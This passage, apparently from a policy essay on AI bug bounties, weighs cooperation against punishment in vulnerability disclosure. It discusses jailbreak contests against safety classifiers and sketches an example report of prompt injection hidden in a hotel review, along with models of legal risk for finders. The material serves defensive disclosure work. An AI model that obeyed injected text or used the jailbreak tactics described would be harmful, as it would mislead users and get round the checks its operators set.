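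AI was only part of the problem. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* relays a Swedish news story saying that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. A rule against AI would have prevented those corrections and been easy to evade. Nobody has established what share of the AI-assisted reports were good, or how many of the bad reports came from amateurs rather than experienced bounty hunters sending out as many claims as they could.

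Curl's decision to stop paying for reports was sensible because it discourages people who send guesses hoping to be paid, while anyone who wants a flaw fixed can still report it. Curl's team also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who waste its time. That threat may deter some of the worst offenders, but it is likely to frighten honest beginners too, since they are the least sure whether their reports are any good.

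An invented example shows how much time triage can take. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, 5 per cent are valid, and each takes half an hour to check. Triagers spend 500 hours finding 50 real flaws, or 10 hours per valid report. If a filter removes half of the 950 invalid reports and a tenth of the valid ones, triagers read 475 invalid and 45 valid reports in 260 hours, or about 5.8 hours per valid report.

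The filter saves 240 hours of staff time but discards reports of five real flaws, which is 48 hours saved for each flaw missed. That might be acceptable if all five are trivial, but it is a serious mistake if any of them lets a stranger read users' mail.

| Situation | Reports checked | Hours spent | Real flaws found | Hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 10 |
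| With the filter | 520 | 260 | 45 | 5.8 |
| No filter, but invalid reports take 10 minutes | 1,000 | 183 | 50 | 3.7 |
| No filter, and invalid reports take two hours | 1,000 | 1,925 | 50 | 38.5 |

In this example, the time it takes to reject a bad report matters more than the number of bad reports. If triagers can reject each one in 10 minutes, they do better than with the filter and lose no valid reports. If the bad reports are plausible AI-written ones that each take two hours to disprove, the whole programme costs almost four times as much. It therefore makes sense to ask finders for evidence that staff can check quickly, such as a saved conversation and a count of attempts, before resorting to rejecting whole types of report.

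Filters may also discard the wrong reports. A filter that favours fluent, technical writing would accept a well-written report of a made-up flaw and reject a clumsy report of a real one. A company the size of OpenAI or Google can pay someone to read the clumsy reports. A small group of volunteers often can't, so it has a much stronger case for strict rules.

### Open reporting and closed testing

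An application form can prevent many bad reports. In the bounty that preceded Anthropic's public challenge, 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, based on their available time, experience of attacking models and ethical judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) estimates that 183 took an active part. They submitted 113 reports over two months, none of which contained a universal jailbreak.

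The number of reports was manageable, and some came from "motivated newcomers" whom the organisers had admitted alongside professionals. Sharma and colleagues do not compare the newcomers' results with the experts'. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The filter had worked, but the report was still useful because it exposed an ordinary software mistake that let participants keep receiving text for a short while after the filter had flagged it.

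The public challenge drew a larger crowd than this bounty, and someone found a universal jailbreak within a week. The two groups attacked different systems and were given different questions, so the results do not show whether open contests work better. The version in the private bounty was so strict that it would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, while the later version refused only slightly more than an unprotected model. Anthropic would have to give both crowds the same system and questions to compare the two approaches.

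OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their current biology bounties to people with relevant experience who accept confidentiality agreements. They do this mainly for security, because every successful participant ends up with a working attack.

An open contest could also train attackers. In its public challenge, Anthropic gave entrants an automated grader that judged whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic acknowledges that a real attacker would not have this help and would have to test an answer by trying to follow its instructions. In an open biology contest, somebody could use the grader to perfect a jailbreak and never submit it. Vetting entrants makes this less likely, but it relies on the company's judgement of people its staff may never have met.

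Anthropic opened its chemical weapons challenge to everyone, so it evidently thought the risk was acceptable for one week and one set of questions. The case for restricting who can take part is stronger when the answers are more dangerous and the feedback is better, and it is very weak for a furniture shop's AI assistant.

Companies can restrict who tests their AI systems on dangerous subjects and still accept reports of flaws from anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced an invitation-only bounty but also asked for reports of universal jailbreaks on biological threats that people had seen on social media or other public forums. A schoolteacher with no experience can send Anthropic a link to one she comes across, but she shouldn't test the jailbreak herself.

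### A usable first report

Amateurs write better reports when asked the right questions. Solyst and colleagues first gave the teenagers an open-ended log, and later a form that asked how harmful the result was, why, whom it could hurt and how to improve it. The teenagers explained their reasoning more fully on the form. By then they also had more practice and instruction, which may account for part of the difference.

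AI tools may also help these finders. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) designed a process in which a person examines a system while AI agents suggest tests, point out possible failures and draft the report. Another agent groups the findings from many people for the company's staff. Such a draft could help a beginner with a real discovery, but she should check every sentence against what she saw. If the draft describes a test she never ran, the triager may reasonably distrust the rest.

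Suppose a retired postman is planning a holiday with a travel company's AI assistant and notices that it keeps recommending the same hotel. He reads the hotel's reviews and finds one that contains a sentence addressed to AI assistants. He might write:

> Your travel assistant may be following instructions hidden in a hotel review. On Tuesday between 2 and 3 pm, I asked it ten times to compare the same three hotels, starting a new chat each time. I was signed in to my own account on your website. It recommended one hotel seven times. In ten more chats, I asked it to ignore guest reviews, and it never recommended that hotel. A link to the review and my exact questions are below. The page does not show which model you use. I don't know whether the review is the cause, and the hotel may simply have good reviews. Other customers could be getting biased advice. I have not told anyone else or changed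 anything on the site. I used an AI tool to correct my spelling, but I ran the tests myself.

He doesn't need to know the term "indirect prompt injection". He opens with the possible harm, gives the time, product and account, and includes what a triager needs to repeat the test. He separates what he saw from what he suspects. If ignoring the reviews made no difference, all seven recommendations would fall in the first ten chats by chance only about once in 650 times, so the company has good reason to look further.

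He can't tell from his test whether the suspicious sentence or the hotel's other reviews affected the answer. An engineer at the company can check by copying the page to a private test site, deleting only that sentence and asking the same question again.

If a jailbreak produced dangerous instructions, he would describe the kind of answer but leave out the text until the company gave him a secure way to send it.

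## Whether cooperation works better than punishment

The retired postman wants nothing from the travel company, but if he suspects that it might call the police, he will probably book his holiday elsewhere and keep quiet. The company will never know that it frightened him. Researchers who try to measure the effect of threats have the same difficulty, because the most important result is the reports that people decide not to send.

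### What to compare

A prosecutor can bring criminal charges against someone who finds a flaw. A company can sue, close the person's account or withhold a bounty, and a bug bounty platform can expel them. Hardly anyone wants to prosecute someone who tests their own account and reports what they find, or to reward someone who copies a customer database and demands money for it. People mostly disagree about cases in between, such as a student who opens three strangers' records to confirm a leak, or a researcher who breaks a company's terms by trying thousands of jailbreaks.

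The answer also depends on what a study measures, which might be the number of valid reports, the time vendors take to repair flaws, the harm to users, or the rate of reoffending. A policy can improve one of these and worsen another. Frequent prosecutions might deter both thieves and people who report flaws, and users would be safer only if this prevented more harm from theft than it caused by leaving flaws unrepaired. A generous bounty might bring in so many reports that repairs slow down.

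Vendors can face a penalty too, because a publication deadline puts them at risk of embarrassment. Someone can therefore consistently support both leniency for finders and pressure on vendors.

### A finder's decision

Suppose a finder reports a flaw only when

*R* − *E* − *pL* > 0

Here *R* is the reward, *E* is the value of the time and effort that reporting takes, *p* is the chance of legal trouble, and *L* is the loss it would cause, so *pL* is the expected legal loss.

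A fairly small legal risk can cancel a modest reward. In an illustrative case, a finder is offered $200 for a report that takes $150 worth of effort and carries a 2 per cent risk of losing $5,000. The expected legal loss is $100, so the finder would end up $50 worse off and stays silent. If the risk falls to 0.2 per cent, the expected loss is only $10, so the finder comes out $40 ahead and reports. The break-even risk is 1 per cent. A company could also leave the risk at 2 per cent and persuade the finder to report by paying more than $250, though a promise not to sue would probably be cheaper.

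The reward is rarely certain. If the finder has an even chance of getting the $200, it is worth $100 to her on average, which is less than her effort is worth, so she would not report the flaw even if there were no legal risk. A safe harbour therefore helps most when people already want to report, and much less when they expect the company to ignore them or reject the flaw as a duplicate.

The effort of reporting a flaw also varies. Longpre and colleagues' study of reporting systems counted four required fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and 18 to 20 on the form from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A flaw that affects several companies multiplies the work.

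Someone who finds a flaw may prefer to post it publicly rather than report it to the company. Many jailbreaks end up on social media, where a post takes little time and may win admiration. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. To persuade people to report privately, a company has to offer them more than a public post does, and they have to know that it wants their reports.

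In the model, testing and reporting are a single decision, but a finder often makes them separately. Once she has found a flaw, she has already done the work of finding it, and staying silent may be very safe because nobody knows what she did. If she reports the flaw, the company learns who she is. A company that threatens people who write to it therefore makes reporting riskier and hardly affects those who keep quiet.

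One threat can influence many people. Longpre and colleagues write in their safe-harbour proposal that many researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first before they begin work, then copy that person's limits. Suppose 100 finders would each report a flaw because they believe the risk is 0.2 per cent. If one well-known arrest persuades them all that the risk is 2 per cent, the model predicts that all 100 will stop reporting, even though the true risk has barely changed.

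### When penalties can coexist with safe harbour

A company or government would like to frighten abusers without frightening finders. That is possible only if it can tell them apart reasonably well.

Suppose an abuser expects to make $1,000 by selling stolen data and has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught and punished. A penalty deters him only if it exceeds $5,000, because a fifth of it must be more than he expects to make. The honest finder gains $50 before legal risk, as in the earlier example. She will report only if her expected legal loss is less than $50, and that loss depends on how often the authorities mistake someone like her for an abuser.

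| Chance of punishing the finder by mistake | Penalty that deters the abuser | Penalty the finder will risk | Penalty that achieves both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Above $5,000 | Below $2,500 | None |
| 1% | Above $5,000 | Below $5,000 | None |
| 0.2% | Above $5,000 | Below $25,000 | Between $5,000 and $25,000 |

If *G* is the abuser's gain, *a* is his chance of punishment and *s* is the finder's, a suitable penalty exists only when *a*/*s* is greater than *G*/(*R* − *E*). In this example the authorities must be more than 20 times as likely to punish the abuser as the finder. Catching more abusers can solve the problem, but a harsher penalty cannot, because it raises both expected losses in the same proportion. If the abuser's chance of punishment rose to 50 per cent, a penalty between $2,000 and $2,500 would work even if the authorities mistakenly punished 2 per cent of finders.

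The more often a penalty falls on the wrong person, the less useful it is to make it severe. This holds for any penalty that people fear, although the arithmetic simplifies real life. Prison has no price in dollars, a thief with no money may not care about a fine, and a frightened student won't calculate anything.

Conduct is usually the best way to tell honest finders from dishonest ones. Rules can specify in advance which actions will make a finder look honest. Under an older version of OpenAI's security rules on Bugcrowd, people who think they have run code outside the sandbox, the sealed-off area where ChatGPT executes programs, must include the output of one harmless command that identifies the system. This lets an honest finder prove her discovery without searching the machine, so someone who goes on to copy files has a much weaker excuse.

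Such rules work less well for people who have never read them. The postman and the schoolgirl may do something clumsy because they don't know what a careful tester would do. A first warning and a chance to explain would correct many of these mistakes with little effort, unless the person has already done serious harm.

### Pressure on vendors

The best-known evidence on how disclosure affects vendors' patching comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), which combined data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The later journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010),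 found nearly the same effect, with disclosure multiplying the chance of a patch at any given moment by almost two and a half.

This figure describes how quickly vendors release patches, not the share of flaws they eventually fix. A vendor with a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any given day while a flaw was secret would have about a 2.4 per cent chance after the flaw became public. If those rates stayed constant, the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 42.

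The study also found evidence for coordination, as vendors responded faster to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC may have had better lines of communication with vendors, and that vendors may have valued its analysis. CERT/CC could also have chosen cases that vendors would have taken seriously anyway. A vendor can respond both to pressure and to a coordinator it trusts, so the two approaches are compatible.

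Nobody assigned vulnerabilities to publication or secrecy at random, so the data is easy to misread. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, replotted the records, which cover 2001 to 2003, as survival curves showing how many vulnerabilities remain unpatched over time. It presents the curves as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster.

Comparing average repair times for published and private flaws can mislead if the two groups contain different kinds of flaws. Suppose publication cuts the repair time for a severe flaw from 30 days to 20, and for a minor flaw from 100 days to 80. If four-fifths of the published flaws are minor and four-fifths of the private ones are severe, repairs take 68 days on average for published flaws and 44 for private ones. Publication would then appear to slow repairs, even though it sped up both kinds. Arora and colleagues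 adjusted for severity and other observable features, so their estimate is more trustworthy than a plain average, but they could not adjust for everything a finder knew when choosing what to publish.

Even a perfect estimate of patching speed would not show how much harm publication causes or prevents. Publication may bring a patch forward by a month, but it may also reveal the flaw to thousands of attackers that afternoon. The study supports using deadlines to get flaws repaired, but it gives no reason to publish everything at once.

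### What programme operators report

Walshe and Simpson (2022), in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure programme effectiveness*, asked the people who run disclosure programmes what they had gained and what had gone wrong. They contacted 950 organisations between February and October 2021. People at 278 of these opened the survey page, 39 completed the survey, and eight gave interviews.

Asked whether reports had changed their security practices, 22 of the 38 who answered said yes, 13 said no and three were unsure. The changes affected how they tested software and set security requirements. Better testing can prevent many flaws beyond the one that was reported and fixed.

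Nine of 12 operators with only a bug bounty reported changes, compared with six of 16 whose programmes offered no set payment. Paid reports may be better, or companies that can afford bounties may have more staff to act on reports. With so few operators in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

Operators in the study complained of duplicate reports, pasted scanner output, and finders who ignored the scope or exaggerated how serious a flaw was. Several said that the people who complained loudest had sent invalid reports. One operator found that testers had strayed into customers' systems and exploited flaws there. Another, who paid no bounties, said he could not make finders identify themselves and so could not take legal action when something went wrong.

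Operators had also worried about finders before they launched their programs. Some legal departments were concerned about letting strangers test the company's systems, and one operator feared that "we'd get something wrong and be dragged on social media". Others worried that impatient finders would harass them. These fears help explain why a company might first respond to a report with a lawyer's letter.

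Some of the bad relations between companies and finders began inside the companies. Development teams resisted fixing valid flaws or put new features first. One operator admitted that low-impact reports could wait for months and that this disillusioned researchers. A finder who has heard nothing for months may send an angry message, which the company may take as proof that finders are unreasonable.

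The operators mostly solved these problems without threats. One stopped paying for low-severity reports. A charity with no money for bounties began sending small gifts and received more useful reports. Another organisation admitted only vetted testers and controlled their accounts, so it could withdraw access from anyone who misbehaved. Withdrawing access is still a sanction, but it is quick and limited, and testers know about it before they start.

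In the survey, fourteen operators said they offered full legal safe harbour, eight said they offered none, and another eight were not sure what they offered. Finders are unlikely to feel safe if a company's own programme staff don't know what protection it offers.

A response rate of 4 per cent leaves a lot of room for selection bias. People who had built a successful programme may have been keener to talk about it, while companies that tried one and gave up were less likely to be on the lists. The researchers also heard only from operators. They could not count finders whom a company had discouraged, or compare security at similar organisations with and without a programme.

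### Whether bounties improve security

Piao and colleagues review earlier work on ordinary software, which found that bounties increase the number of reports, often for less money than companies would spend on equivalent security work of their own. They think it is unclear whether the same programmes will work for AI. More reports do not necessarily mean fewer attacks, since the extra reports may describe trivial flaws or flaws that attackers would never have found.

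*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) uses game theory to study bug bounties. In the model, a software vendor decides when to release a product and whether to run a bounty, while ethical and malicious hackers race to find its flaws. A higher bounty leads ethical hackers to try harder, so they are more likely to find a severe flaw first. The vendor makes more money, which helps explain why bounties have spread.

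In the model, a vendor with a bounty programme also releases its software earlier and with more potential vulnerabilities, because it expects outsiders to find some of them. Customers get the product sooner but may carry more of the risk during the first months. This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect in real companies would have to be measured. It is still a reason not to treat the number of bounties paid as a measure of safety.

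AI companies have published little evidence that would settle whether cooperation works better than punishment. The award totals for OpenAI's security and safety programmes come from people who read them off Bugcrowd at different times. Fortune (2023) reported 14 security awards the day after OpenAI announced that programme in April 2023. Infosecurity Magazine reported 409 when the safety programme opened in March 2026. A few days later, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported 417, plus the first two safety awards.

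*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the safety programme had made only six awards. It also gives the average payout over the previous three months as $250, the programme's minimum.

| Programme and date | Awards so far | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| Security, April 2023 | 14 | $1,287.50 |
| Security, late March 2026 | 417 | $590.95 over three months |
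| Safety, late March 2026 | 2 | $500 |
| Safety, June 2026 | 6 | $250 over three months |

Quinn's figures are consistent with a total of six awards but don't prove it. The two averages are compatible if the first two awards had dropped out of the three-month window by the time of the post. Otherwise the other four would have averaged $125, half the $250 minimum. If those four were $250 each, the programme had paid about $2,000 in total. Its top reward is $7,500. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four people in a single week-long challenge.

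The start date is less certain than the total. According to the forum post, the programme began in July 2025, but OpenAI announced the public launch on 25 March 2026, and there may have been a private phase before that. The programme made about two awards a month counting from March, or about one every two months counting from July. The security programme averaged roughly 12 a month over its first three years, but it covers more kinds of flaw and had much longer to become known.

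The forum post gives three possible explanations for the low total. It presents as most likely that OpenAI's products are already robust. The other two are that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI accepts as little as possible to save money. A fourth possibility is that researchers are finding plenty of flaws that do not qualify, because OpenAI's rules exclude jailbreaks and require an outsider's prompt injection to work at least half the time.

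The total alone is not enough to choose between these explanations. Six awards from ten reports would suggest that few people were looking for flaws, while six from 2,000 would suggest poor reports, strict rules or unfair decisions. An outsider would need to read some of the rejected reports to know which. The post sensibly recommends that AI companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, and study whether the programmes help. OpenAI could publish the number of reports, the number of valid reports and the median time to repair without revealing any working attacks.

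### Legal threats against finders

Surveys show that many security researchers worry about the law. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) convened a group on vulnerability disclosure in 2015, and in December 2016 the group published a survey of how researchers reported flaws. In it, 60 per cent of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor, but 92 per cent said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure.

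The two figures are consistent if people fear some vendors but report to others, or if they are afraid and report anyway. Neither figure measures the share of reports that fear prevented. People are likely to answer cautiously when asked what "might" stop them. The survey could also reach only people who still thought of themselves as researchers, so someone who gave up after a lawyer's letter would probably never have seen it.

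The FreeHour case in Malta shows what people who report flaws fear. In 2022, a group of computer science students examined FreeHour, an app students use to share timetables, and found a flaw that exposed users' data. They emailed the company, gave it three months to fix the flaw before they published, and mentioned a possible reward. Maltese newspapers later reported that police arrested the students, strip-searched them and took their computers.

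The email would have looked fairly ordinary to a security professional. Three months is close to Google Project Zero's old deadline, and many companies pay for reports. Someone who had never heard of vulnerability disclosure could read it as a demand for money backed by a threat. The students had also tested the app without the company's permission, so they could not point to any published rules.

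The students could have lowered the risk by leaving the reward out of the first email and asking a coordinator to pass the report on. FreeHour could have lowered it further with a short disclosure policy. The police could have asked an independent expert to read the email before making any arrests. The students suffered most from these failures, and did so before any court had considered whether they had done wrong.

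One case cannot show how often companies call the police, and successful disclosures rarely make the news. But people who find flaws read about arrests. If the decision model is even roughly right, the main harm may have been that other students who found flaws in other companies' products decided not to report them.

AI researchers more often describe losing accounts than facing arrest. Longpre and colleagues note in their safe-harbour paper that researchers disagree about whether to warn a company before publishing and how much of a prompt to release. When norms are this vague, careful researchers may avoid work that no company would have punished.

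### Warnings, arrests and young offenders

Evidence about young people comes mostly from research on cybercrime, not disclosure. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) studied services that let customers pay a small fee to knock someone offline, usually by flooding their connection with traffic. Many customers are young people who play online games. The researchers compared weekly counts of attacks before and after police action.

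Widely publicised court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. When police shut down a single service, attacks fell briefly. In December 2018, a much larger FBI operation made arrests and closed several services, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Making the services hard to buy evidently deterred attacks more than severe sentences did.

Advertisements also seemed to work. For about six months from December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search advertisements that told people looking for these services that the attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. This comparison makes the result more convincing than a before-and-after count for Britain alone. But the researchers counted only attacks, so they could not tell who had read an advertisement or whether a few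 heavy users accounted for the change.

These results suggest that a cheap warning at the right moment can deter a teenager who has not thought about the law, but they do not show that it would encourage anyone to report a flaw. Someone who pays to knock a rival offline has found nothing that a company could fix, so frightening him does not prevent a useful report.

Britain and the Netherlands have also tried to steer young people with useful skills away from computer crime. The National Crime Agency's Cyber Choices programme explains what the Computer Misuse Act forbids and points young people towards legal ways to use their skills. The Dutch Hack_Right scheme is for young people who have already committed a computer offence, usually their first. It offers them supervised work, often with help from a security company, as part of their punishment or instead of it.

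It is hard to measure whether cooperation reduces reoffending more than punishment does. The first evaluation of Hack_Right looked mostly at how the scheme ran, and few young people had completed it by then. Staff also choose participants who seem likely to benefit, which can make a scheme look more effective than it is. Suppose 10 per cent of first offenders and 40 per cent of persistent offenders would reoffend regardless of how they were treated. If first offenders make up 90 per cent of the people in a scheme but only 30 per cent of those who go to court, and the rest are persistent offenders, then 13 per cent of the scheme group and 31 per cent of the court group will reoffend. The scheme would appear to cut reoffending by more than half even though it had no effect.

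A fair test would compare similar people, ideally by allocating places at random when there are too many suitable candidates. It would also follow them for several years and count offences that did not lead to arrest. Until such a test is done, the better argument for these schemes is that they do a young person less harm than a criminal record does and may teach her a useful skill.

### The case for sanctions

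Sanctions are easiest to justify against extortion. Someone who finds a serious flaw might expect $250 from a bounty programme and $50,000 by threatening a company. No realistic bounty can compete with that, and raising it only gives an extortionist a higher starting point for negotiation. If extortion went unpunished, some people who now report flaws would make threats instead because they paid better. Companies would then have good reason to distrust everyone else who wrote to them.

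A firm rule against extortion also protects honest finders. It should punish demanding money in return for silence, since asking whether a bounty exists and publishing after a known deadline are both normal. The FreeHour students' email set a deadline and mentioned a reward, which is why companies and police need to understand the difference before they act.

Data theft is different because a company can fix the flaw within a day but still cannot recall 10,000 medical records from a thief's computer. Someone who copies all of them has gone far beyond what a report requires, and promptly emailing the company afterwards should not excuse the copying.

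AI companies' most effective sanction is closing the accounts of people who repeatedly misuse their models. Attacks on models often work only some of the time, so an abuser needs many attempts. If a jailbreak succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a script needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of success. If the company closes each account after 50 suspicious attempts, the abuser has less than a 5 per cent chance per account and needs about 14 accounts for even odds. The company can impose a ban without proving anything in court, and the ban limits the abuser's attempts even if the threat of it does not deter him.

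An account ban that stops an abuser also stops a linguist measuring how often a jailbreak works, so bans need the kind of registration and appeal that a technical safe harbour provides. A ban takes away only an account and can be reversed, while a criminal charge would follow a mistaken finder for years. It makes sense to use bans early and keep prosecution for people who steal, extort, sabotage or continue after a clear personal warning.

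None of these arguments supports punishing a finder merely for breaking the terms of service. A violation may be a sign of abuse, but the terms deliberately prohibit jailbreaking, so every researcher who tests for jailbreaks properly will also violate them. The company can learn much more about whether a finder meant harm from what she did with the result.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

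Arora and colleagues could compare how long vendors took to release patches because each patch has a release date. A jailbreak repair is harder to date. An AI company may add a filter on Monday, retrain the model in the autumn and still see one attempt in 1,000 succeed. Counting the filter as a repair would make pressure look very effective, but researchers who waited for the jailbreak to stop working altogether might never record a repair. They would need to define a repair in advance, for instance as a success rate below a stated level, and measure how long the company takes to reach it.

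Publishing a flaw in an AI system also carries different risks and benefits. A published jailbreak may be ready to use, but a company that hosts its own model can protect every user at once. The old estimates may therefore understate both the harm and the benefit of pressuring an AI company through publication.

Cooperation depends on companies answering reports, and AI companies have not always done so. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told the makers of several commercial language systems about an attack that used invisible changes to the text's encoding. The researchers received little response, and most of the makers had not fixed the problem at the time. If AI companies receive few reports, this may be because finders have learned not to expect a reply, and neither a larger bounty nor a weaker threat would change that expectation.

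The likely penalties also differ, because someone who tests a chatbot can lose her account automatically. Suppose a researcher faces a 10 per cent chance of a ban that would cost her $1,000 in wasted work. Her expected loss is $100, the same as from a 2 per cent risk of a $5,000 legal bill. A company's promise not to sue might not change her decision if the company keeps suspending accounts.

Evidence from youth crime applies least well to AI. A teenager who buys a cyberattack wants to hurt somebody, while one who jailbreaks a chatbot may only want to see whether he can. An advertisement warning everyone who searches for jailbreaks about prison would reach that second teenager and the people most likely to report a jailbreak. A better advertisement would show them where to send a report and what they may safely test, with a short warning about stealing data.

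Companies could test much of this themselves. An AI company with several products could extend a legal and technical safe harbour to a random selection of them, and to the rest a year later. During that year, it could compare the two groups by the number of valid reports, the time to repair, and the number of accounts closed for real abuse. One company might have too few products for a firm answer, so several would have to pool their results. They would also need to advertise both groups of products equally, because extra reports in the first month might otherwise come from people who had only just learned that the company wanted reports.
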